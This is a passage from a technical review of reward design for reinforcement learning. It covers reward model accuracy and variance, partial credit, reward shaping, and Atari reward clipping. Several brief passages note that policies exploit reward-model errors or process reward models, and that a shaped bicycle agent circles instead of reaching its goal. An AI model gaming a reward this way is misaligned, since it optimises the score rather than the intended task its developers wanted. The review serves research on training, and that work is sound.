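Accuracy clearly matters at the low end, where the worst reward model made the policy much worse than it was before training. Among the nine decent-to-good models, however, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark had no visible effect on the policy. The best policy scored 60.7 and was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.5. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so these results show how good each policy became rather than how quickly it improved.

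The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores trained the worst policies outside the weak group. These reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterward. The top scorer, at 72.6, raised the policy's average by just 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a smaller KL penalty and found the same gap.

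Yet the same three reward models were the best of the 17 at picking among Tulu's own answers, at least on the test questions, so the problem probably wasn't how they ranked those answers. Their scores may have differed too little between answers for training to use, or may have become unreliable once training had changed the answers. The experiment did not measure reward variance, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

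Earlier papers had found signs of the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to give worse results after training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues named the problem in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024). It is one of three papers that Razin and colleagues cite for the observation that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models.

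### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation based on reward variance. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts, measured on the starting policy. They prove that the time t needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

The bound applies to both the reward used in training and true quality. Dividing the variance by 8 doubles the minimum time, and dividing it by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10. If the eight programs' scores were bunched between 0.50 and 0.53, the minimum time would be about 8.5 times as long.

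The proof first shows that the gradient is close to zero when the policy's likely outcomes have nearly the same reward. Training could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly once the policy started to move, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small. The gradient therefore stays small near the starting policy, which makes training slow.

The constant C depends on the size of the desired improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum length L of an answer, and J, a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the model's predictions. The minimum is very small in absolute terms because C is divided by 8L²J², and 8L² alone is about two million for answers of up to 512 tokens. The theorem helps explain how training time scales with variance, but it can't be used to predict how long a real run will take.

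A reward model can rank perfectly and still have arbitrarily low variance, and the second theorem builds on this. For any starting policy, all rewards can be compressed into the interval between 0 and 1/T while keeping them in the right order. The reward model is then perfectly accurate, but its variance is at most 1/T², and the time to improve grows in proportion to T. Since T can be arbitrarily large, training can be arbitrarily slow.

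Suppose a second reward model gives a reward of 1 to a single good answer and almost nothing to the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order. It correctly ranks only the pairs that include the good answer, so with 1,000 possible answers its accuracy is at most 0.2 per cent. But it trains the policy quickly, in a time roughly inversely proportional to the good answer's starting probability. These are extreme cases, and they don't mean that accuracy is bad for training. The general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

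The third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose a mathematics problem has two good solutions, a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction. Reward model A gives 1 to the proof by induction and −1 to everything else, and reward model B does the same for the proof by contradiction. A policy that sometimes produces the induction proof but almost never the other gets varied rewards from A and nearly constant rewards from B, so it learns quickly from A and slowly from B. B is better for a policy with the opposite tendencies, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

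All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples. The first theorem covers any language model that produces text token by token. The second and third also assume a *tabular* policy, in which every answer has its own adjustable number, so what the policy learns about one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones. Razin and colleagues also note that J could in theory grow during training and make up for low variance.

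### Seven rewards for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as true quality. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using about 33,000 to train reward models and about 8,300 to train the policy.

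The five trained reward models differed only in their data. One was trained entirely on *on-policy* pairs, whose answers the policy itself had written. For the others, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of the prompts had on-policy pairs, and the rest had *off-policy* pairs from UltraFeedback, written by other models. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its rewards for half of the prompts multiplied by 0.001, which compressed the scores but left the model perfectly accurate. The seventh was ArmoRM unchanged.

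| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward to have a total variance of 1 across all prompts and answers, so the variances in the table are comparable. Part of that total comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, and this part is the reward variance in the table. The rest comes from differences between prompts, some of which receive higher scores whatever the answer. A policy gradient compares answers to the same prompt, so it can use only the first part. That part was about a quarter of the total for the true reward, compared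 with 63 per cent for the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers.

The policy gradient method was RLOO, which compares each answer with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. After one epoch, which here covered half of the prompts, the gain in true reward across the six reward models had these correlations with their properties:

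| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.94 |

The compressed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In roughly the first two epochs, training on some learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

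These results support the theory, but less firmly than the correlations suggest. With six reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so we cannot tell from those five which of the two matters. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy depends on the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train a policy slowly. They note that accuracy need not correlate negatively in other collections of reward models.

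The compressed model is also unusual because multiplying the rewards for half of the prompts by 0.001 practically removes those prompts from training. Unsurprisingly, the policy improved more slowly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely cancel the compression. The comparison with the true reward is better evidence because the true reward's scores were not altered.

Replications with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results. In three versions of the experiment, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was between 0.26 and 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in two versions, at 0.89 and 0.73, but only at 0.29 in the third. The reward models in that version had similar variances to begin with, so differences in variance could account for little of the difference in gain.

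In a further run, Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward model by its own average variance within prompts. All six then started with the same average variance, so variance no longer gave any of them an advantage under the theorem's minimum. Their original variances still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in the reward used for training, but only 0.28 with the gain in true reward. The researchers take this as a sign that their finding doesn't depend on the method of rescaling. It also suggests that the size of the gaps doesn't fully explain the result, and that a reward model with a large share of its spread within prompts differs from the others in some other way. Multiplying all rewards by a constant, which raises the variance, didn't change the trends either. Razin and colleagues suggest that it amplifies the noise in the gradient along with the signal.

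### Fast at first, then worse

The advantage of the less accurate reward models was temporary. Over six epochs, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a learned reward model than when it was trained on the true reward itself. Razin and colleagues warn that the true reward can also fall as the policy begins to exploit the reward model's errors. The risk was highest for reward models that ranked UltraFeedback's answers well but the policy's own answers poorly. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also moved less far from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence, to reach the same true reward.

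Reward variance therefore mostly affects how fast training changes the policy, while accuracy mostly affects whether those changes improve it. Developers often stop after a few epochs, partly to avoid reward hacking, and in such short runs a less accurate reward model can train a better policy if its scores vary more.

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows each reward model's *RewardBench* score and the gain in true reward for three policies of about a billion parameters each.

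| Reward model | *RewardBench* score | Gain, Pythia-1B fine-tuned | Gain, Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned | Gain, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy had a different best reward model, although the lead for Pythia-1B was within the variation between runs. The reward model with the highest *RewardBench* score was best for only one policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scored 16 points lower, was clearly the best for the fine-tuned Llama model. It was also the most accurate of the four on UltraFeedback's answer pairs, so the mismatch is partly because *RewardBench* tests different prompts from the ones used in training.

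High reward variance does not guarantee a better policy. Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and its own score rose the most in every case. With the fine-tuned Llama model, that score rose by 0.90, but the true reward rose by only 0.27, the smallest gain of the four. A wide spread of scores doesn't help if much of it is unrelated to quality, and RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on every policy's answers.

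All four reward models' scores varied much less across answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (variance 0.26 to 0.34) than across answers from the fine-tuned Llama model (0.50 to 0.64). True reward also increased less for the Instruct model, as the theory predicts. But the two policies differ in their earlier training, which may leave the Instruct model less room to improve.

### Counting only the mistakes that matter

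Accuracy may predict training results poorly because it counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues argue that some mistakes do little harm to a policy gradient. Training generally makes an answer less likely if its reward is below the policy's average, even if the reward model misranks it against another poor answer. Mistakes about answers the policy almost never produces also have little effect. Some mistakes can even help, such as giving a low reward to a mediocre answer that the policy would otherwise get stuck on.

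They turn the first of these points into a new measure. Each test example has a preferred answer y⁺ and one or more worse answers y⁻. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts the example as correct if

max r(y⁻) < r(y⁺)

and *harm-aware ranking accuracy* counts it as correct if

max r(y⁻) < max{ r(y⁺), V̄ }

where V̄ is the average reward that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to that prompt. Suppose the average is 0, the preferred answer gets −0.8 and the worse answer gets −0.5. The order is wrong, but training will tend to suppress both answers, so the new measure doesn't count a mistake. If the worse answer gets 0.5 instead, training will tend to promote it, and both measures count a mistake.

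Shang and colleagues tested this on four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each language model three times with each of 13 reward models, again using UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the true reward. They checked how well each version of accuracy predicted which reward models would produce the largest gains. They also computed the *regret* of picking the most accurate reward model, which is the percentage of the best available gain lost by picking it.

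Compared with ordinary accuracy, the harm-aware measure usually correlated more strongly with the gain in true reward and had lower regret. Results were similar with a different simulated judge, with another set of prompts, and when a GPT model compared the final answers. Giving less weight to examples with improbable answers did not consistently help, so mistakes about rare answers are probably not the main weakness of ordinary accuracy.

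Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be distinguished from chance, so the improved measure may have no predictive value for any one language model. A lack of variety in the reward models can't easily explain the weak correlations, because Shang and colleagues chose models with a wide range of *RewardBench 2* scores.

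The new measure can also be too lenient. If the policy's own answers are much better than those in the test set, nearly all the worse answers will score below the policy's average, and the reward model will get close to full marks without having to rank anything correctly. The measure would then show little about how the reward model ranks the policy's own answers, which it will have to score during training. Shang and colleagues conclude that a reliable test may need more than adjustments to ranking accuracy.

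## Does partial credit help?

Partial credit, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes, gives an incomplete success a higher reward than a complete failure. This breaks many of the ties that make groups of attempts uninformative under pass/fail. Partial credit also rewards a policy for progress on tasks that it can't yet complete. That only helps if partly correct outcomes are steps towards fully correct ones, which is true of only some tasks.

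### Tool calls and arithmetic

Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, found that finer credit helped language models call external tools, such as a food-ordering service, for people who don't write in English. The models often choose the right tool but fill in a value in the wrong language, such as "gluten-free bread" when the customer asked for "pan sin gluten", so the call fails. Chauhan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on Spanish requests with three rewards.

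| Reward | What it distinguishes | Values in the right language | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Correct calls, calls with only the language wrong, and all others | 61.3% | 43.3% |
| Stepwise | Six levels, according to how far the call is right | 72.2% | 51.0% |
| Per value | Early steps as above, then an average score over the individual values | 74.0% | 55.3% |

In one example, two currency conversions differed only in the language of some values. The coarse reward gave both 0 and the stepwise reward gave both 1.5, but the per-value reward gave them 1.375 and 2.125.

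Elsewhere, the paper reports 66.9 per cent of calls correct for what appears to be the same model, algorithm and finest reward, so results may vary between runs by about as much as the 12-point difference between rewards. Training the model to imitate correct calls made 67.4 per cent of calls correct, which was better than any of the three rewards, but it reduced accuracy on English mathematics problems from 70.8 to 62.2 per cent, while GRPO left that accuracy almost unchanged.

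In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared two rewards for training the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. One reward was pass/fail on the final answer. The other was the proportion of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the written solution, with a penalty for answers more than 1.5 times as long as that solution. Final accuracy was 63.7 per cent with the step-level reward and 53.8 per cent with the answer-only reward.

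In the paper's formulas, each reward is a single number for the whole answer, so the step-level reward is finer but no more frequent. It also uses more information, because it compares the model's work with a full solution. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a finer reward from the effect of that extra information. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. The step-trained model's higher accuracy didn't come with better reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, 22 per cent of its solutions were logically valid throughout, compared with 40 per cent of the answer-trained model's.

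Mixing the two rewards gave 61.1 per cent accuracy with a weight of 0.9 on steps, 57.4 with 0.5 and 49.3 with 0.1. The 0.1 weight did worse than giving no credit for steps. *SCRIBE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason and use tools. In contrast to the earlier results, the model's accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 92.1 per cent with a weight of 0.1 on intermediate steps to 95.8 with 0.3, then fell to 91.0 with 0.5 and 82.7 with 0.7.

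These weights are hard to interpret because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group where every final answer is wrong, only the step scores differ, so the advantages are the same whether the step scores have a weight of 0.1 or 0.9. Even a small weight can have a large effect on the hardest problems. The weight matters in groups with both correct and wrong final answers. If step scores run from 0 to 1, any weight below one half guarantees that a correct final answer outranks a wrong one.

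Many tasks have no written solution to compare with, so the step scores often come from a process reward model. According to *VeriGate* (2026), checking the final answer is reliable but doesn't directly show which steps helped, while a process reward model scores every step but may be biased and open to reward hacking. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such models can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. Its method centres the step scores of wrong solutions, so the scores can still separate better wrong solutions from worse ones without raising the reward for wrong solutions overall. The method improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

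### Why a policy can settle for a mediocre outcome

Even a score that measures quality perfectly can slow training. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient training may concentrate the policy on a mediocre outcome it already produces often, and then take a very long time to shift it to the best one.

This happens because the size of an update depends on an outcome's probability as well as its advantage. In a tabular policy, where each outcome has its own adjustable number (its *logit*), training changes the number for outcome y at the rate

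π(y) · A(y)

With equal advantages, an outcome that the policy produces ten times as often gets ten times the push.

In one of their experiments, the best outcome has a reward of 1, a mediocre outcome has 0.8, and three bad outcomes each have −1. The policy starts with a probability of 0.05 for the best outcome and 0.5 for the mediocre one. The initial average reward is therefore 0, so each outcome's advantage equals its reward. The last column shows the results when the mediocre outcome also gets −1.

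| Outcome | Starting probability | Reward | Push | Push if the mediocre outcome gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad outcome | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the accurate reward, the mediocre outcome gets eight times as much push as the best one. Because the probabilities sum to one, an outcome becomes more likely only if its push is above the policy's average, which is 0.135 here. The best outcome gets 0.05, so training initially makes it less likely.

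As the policy concentrates on the mediocre outcome, the average reward rises towards 0.8 and the best outcome's advantage falls towards 0.2. By then the best outcome's probability is very small, so the policy barely moves towards it. If the reward mistakenly gives the mediocre outcome −1 instead, only the best outcome is reinforced, so the policy moves directly to it and training is faster than with the correct reward.

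The theorem compares how long these two rewards take to bring the policy close to the best possible quality. For any length of time T, the accurate reward takes at least T longer if the best outcome's starting probability p is small enough. In the proof, the accurate reward takes a time of at least order p^(−14/13), and the altered one takes at most order p^(−1). The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly as p shrinks, only roughly tripling when p becomes a million times smaller.

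The theorem assumes exact gradients, so sampling larger groups would not remove the problem. It also assumes a single prompt and outcomes that share no features. Shang and colleagues then relax the last assumption. If the mediocre and best outcomes have similar features, making one more likely also favours the other, and the mediocre outcome need not delay learning the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best outcome. A program with one small bug probably shares most of its features with the correct program, whereas a brute-force program that passes most tests may share few.

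### Half credit for each of two instructions

Shang and colleagues tested this prediction on Qwen3-1.7B. They added the same two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 prompts. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the starting model was noticeably more likely to follow one instruction than the other, a policy trained with half credit could end up following only the easier one, while a policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, the policy usually learned both with either reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

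However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the setting where it could beat half credit, the policy learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The result depended on whether the policy happened to produce enough fully correct responses during training. Outcomes varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable.

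This experiment's large groups of 96 responses per prompt probably helped the all-or-nothing reward. If 0.5 per cent of responses follow both instructions, a group of 96 contains at least one such response 38 per cent of the time, compared with only 4 per cent for a group of eight.

With some other pairs of instructions, half credit quickly taught the model to follow both, even from an unequal start. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed on these pairs, usually because the starting model almost never followed both instructions at once. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported ones that illustrate each kind of result, so the experiments show that half credit can backfire but not how often.

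### Whether denser credit repays its cost

Partial credit for code takes little extra computation, because the checker runs the tests anyway. Crediting each part of a mathematical solution can take much more. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured the computation used by a *Monte-Carlo reward*. This method cuts each solution at five points and has the model complete it four times from each cut. The share of completions with a correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. Each segment gets credit for how much it changes that chance, so a segment that raises it from 25 to 75 per cent gets +0.5.

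Singh and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, with a Monte-Carlo version, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and problems from MATH. The result depended on what they held equal. The Monte-Carlo version's extra completions made up 91 per cent of all the text it generated in training, so with the same number of tokens it made 50 updates, while ordinary GRPO made 584.

| Held equal | Accuracy of Monte-Carlo reward relative to ordinary GRPO |
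|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

(The gap in training time is smaller because generating completions is cheaper per token than training on them.)

Versions that used fewer extra completions lost less. With one completion per cut instead of four, the deficit was 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. Two further versions used a *critic*, which predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal state and so needs no extra completions. At equal tokens, both came within a point of ordinary GRPO, one slightly ahead and one slightly behind. At equal training time, they trailed by 0.7 and 1.2 points. The Monte-Carlo reward can also hurt when its extra compute isn't counted. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, giving it a large weight reduced accuracy by 12.4 points.

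Choosing problems with a predicted pass rate near one half was a better use of computation, adding 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B with the same number of tokens. But ordinary GRPO came within half a point of these results when Singh and colleagues doubled its initial learning rate.

The main experiments used small models, short solutions and short runs. Credit for individual steps may help more on long tasks, where a single grade at the end gives little information about what went wrong. The study also concerns how to divide credit within a solution, so it isn't evidence against grading the final result more finely when the finer grade takes no extra work to get.

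### Moving from partial credit to pass/fail

Partial credit can get training started and later hold it back, so one option is to use it only at the beginning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct never produced a fully correct program, even with 128 attempts per puzzle.

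When Sun and colleagues trained a model with pass/fail alone, it made no progress because every attempt failed. Training on the fraction of tests passed helped at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no programs passing every test. They then switched a model trained briefly on partial credit to pass/fail. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of its programs were fully correct. After that, the success rate rose abruptly and ended near 100 per cent.

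Partial credit had apparently made full successes just common enough for pass/fail rewards to reinforce them. The plateau under partial credit resembles the stall Shang and colleagues describe, although this experiment predates their theorem and doesn't test it directly. A short period of partial credit also made training faster and smoother when the starting model had a small but non-zero success rate.

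The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles. The fraction of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but no program passed them all. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on other puzzles. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the original family, which also involves finding patterns, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about numerical values did not.

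*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the reward separately for each problem. If fewer than half of eight attempts succeed, the policy tries again with a list of sub-questions that lead up to the main question. The sub-questions are worth up to half a point, and the final answer is worth the other half. Credit for the sub-questions stops at the first mistake, and the final answer counts only if every sub-question is right. With four sub-questions, a policy that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, whatever it answers next. This prevents it from collecting credit for lucky guesses later in the list. Problems that the policy already solves at least half the time keep the pass/fail reward.

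A second stage returns to the original problems. Wrong final answers get 0, and a language-model judge grades the reasoning behind correct ones, so partial credit now distinguishes only among solutions with correct answers. With Qwen3-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests was 55.8 per cent for ordinary GRPO, 65.9 per cent after the first stage and 66.4 per cent after the second. The second stage's main effect was to shorten solutions by about 16 per cent.

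Using sub-questions for every problem, rather than only selected ones, reduced the first-stage result to 58.5 per cent. Mixing the two stages instead of running them in order reduced the final result to 61.0 per cent. But sub-questions provide hints as well as partial credit, so the finer reward may not explain all of the gain. Liu and colleagues gave both methods the same optimiser budget, but that budget doesn't count the extra attempts at hard problems.

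Gradually phasing a poor graded reward in or out during training is unlikely to make up for its flaws. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with a graded reward that combined several measures, including how close the answer was to the correct number, the probability the model assigned to its own text, and the length and wording of its reasoning. Final accuracy was 28 per cent with this reward and 40 per cent with pass/fail plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Two schedules that shifted gradually between these rewards, one in each direction, both reached 33 per cent.

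Closeness to the correct number is a weak measure of quality here, since an answer of 41 instead of 42 may come from entirely wrong reasoning. Sahoo found that the policy quickly raised the easier parts of the graded score but had trouble becoming more accurate. However, each result comes from one run and 100 test problems, and the 12-point difference between the pass/fail and graded rewards is less than two standard errors.

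### Credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers training robots and other agents have long used *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the classic paper of that name, uses a bicycle example to explain how this can go wrong. The rider loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. Suppose we add 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the rider can gain a point per round trip forever, and the best policy is to never reach the goal.

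Klassen quotes a real experiment with a similar result. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk for a robot footballer that gets extra reward for reaching the ball.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. It gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as minus the estimated distance to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

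F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the rider gains 3 points for moving forward and loses 3 for moving back. The round trip no longer earns anything extra.

Over a whole attempt, the potentials in the middle cancel. If the attempt starts in state s₀ and ends after T moves in state s_T, the extra rewards add up to

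γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Setting the final potential to zero leaves −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's value by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, this form is also necessary. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy come out best unless we know more about the environment.

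Potential-based shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, it has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is, so a good potential gives the agent better estimates to start from. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that it sped up learning only slightly, but that the size of the extra rewards needed less careful tuning than in ordinary shaping.

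This form of shaping has no effect on a language model that gets one total reward per answer, because it adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt, which leaves the advantages unchanged. It can only help an algorithm that gives different parts of an answer different credit. The Monte-Carlo reward that Singh and colleagues tested is an example of this shaping, with the estimated chance of success as the potential.

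Ordinary partial credit doesn't meet the condition, because a program that passes half of its tests keeps its half point at the end. This doesn't matter if the policy can learn to solve every task, since the best policy then earns full marks with or without partial credit, but it can matter otherwise. Suppose one policy solves 40 per cent of tasks completely and passes no tests on the rest, while another always passes half of the tests. Partial credit gives the first an average of 0.4 and the second 0.5, even though the second never produces a working program.

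Training may also fail to find the best policy even when that policy stays unchanged. In Shang and colleagues' example, rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 rank the outcomes correctly, but the policy still stops improving.

### When to give partial credit

The choice between pass/fail and partial credit depends first on how often the policy already succeeds completely. At a success rate of 1 per cent, nearly half of all groups of 64 attempts contain at least one success, so pass/fail can work if the developer can run large groups. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.6 per cent of groups contain one. Training then needs another source of signal to get started, such as partial credit or similar but easier problems.

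If the policy sometimes succeeds, partial credit is most useful when a partly correct outcome needs only a small repair, such as a tool call with one value in the wrong language. But a response that follows an easy instruction and ignores a difficult one may be no closer to following both than one that ignores both. During training, developers can track full successes separately from the average reward. If the reward has levelled off and full successes remain rare, the policy may have settled on partly correct outcomes, and switching to pass/fail is worth trying.

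Whether partial credit helps also depends on where it comes from. Tests that the checker already runs take little extra compute and give repeatable results. Scores from a learned model are less dependable, so it is safer to combine them with the final result so that a wrong answer never ranks above a right one. Credit that requires many extra completions leaves less compute for updates, so it has to improve each update enough to make up for having fewer of them.

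Partial success is sometimes valuable in itself. A travel plan that meets nine of ten requests may be nearly as good as a perfect one. Partial credit then reflects real quality, and switching to pass/fail would teach the policy that such a plan is no better than one that meets no requests. But a program that fails even one test may be useless, in which case partial credit is only a training aid and can be removed once the policy no longer needs it.

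## How does the scale of the reward change which behaviour is learned?

How finely a reward measures outcomes affects which behaviour training favours, as well as how quickly the agent learns it. Policies that behave quite differently can earn the same coarse reward, and changing the scale can reverse which of two policies earns more. Researchers encountered this problem early with agents that play Atari games, because scores vary so much between games.

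### Clipped scores in Atari games

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, an agent that learned dozens of Atari 2600 games with the same settings for each. The reward at each step was the change in the game's score. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so the team clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

Clipping rewards kept DQN's training stable. DQN's network predicts the total future reward of each possible action, counting later rewards for less, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Larger rewards mean larger prediction errors and therefore larger updates, so a step size that suits one game can be far too big or too small for another. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) found that typical gradient sizes across 57 games spanned more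 than six orders of magnitude with the original scores and almost four with clipped ones.

But clipping also changed the goal. Most Atari games give few nonzero rewards smaller than 1, so a clipped agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. This makes no difference in Pong. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, but both are worth 1 after clipping, according to *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Eating a ghost is also worth 1 after clipping.

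In Bowling, clipping the reward removes most of the information about how good a throw was. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) considers a game with a single throw and a reward equal to the number of pins knocked down. After clipping, every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal, and a strike earns no more than knocking down one pin. Clipping may not be the only difficulty in the full game. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) reports that an agent that gave later rewards full weight did better at Bowling than leading agents of the time, although it did badly overall. That agent also received unclipped scores, so the result doesn't show how much each change helped.

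Clipping also distorts penalties in Skiing. The player loses points for time spent on the slope, and the game adds five seconds at the end for each missed gate. Clipping shrinks this final penalty to −1 however many gates the player missed, making it no larger than the penalty for one ordinary step. The best policy under the clipped reward is therefore to reach the bottom quickly and ignore the gates. The unclipped reward is also hard to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls it malformed and sparse, and instead trained agents on a reward for the skier's orientation and speed, with a large bonus when the score changed.

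### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed *Pop-Art* to keep updates at a manageable size without hiding the differences between rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the totals the network must predict. The network learns the normalised total, (total − μ)/σ, and the agent converts its output n back into points with σn + μ. GRPO normalises rewards similarly, but it uses statistics from one group of attempts, while Pop-Art uses statistics from the whole course of training.

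Changing μ and σ would normally change all of the agent's predictions, including accurate ones. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer at the same moment:

w′ = wσ/σ′  and  b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Suppose the network outputs 2 when μ is 0 and σ is 10, so it predicts 20 points. The agent then finds much larger rewards, which raise μ to 50 and σ to 100. The adjusted network outputs −0.3, so it still predicts 100 × (−0.3) + 50 = 20 points. Because the normalisation is linear, a ghost worth 1,600 points still counts for 160 times as much as a dot worth 10.

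Van Hasselt and colleagues compared two versions of Double DQN, an improved DQN, one trained with clipped rewards and the other with Pop-Art. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping made ghosts worth no more than pellets to the agent, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art also raised scores sharply in Centipede and Gopher but lowered them substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. It did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games.

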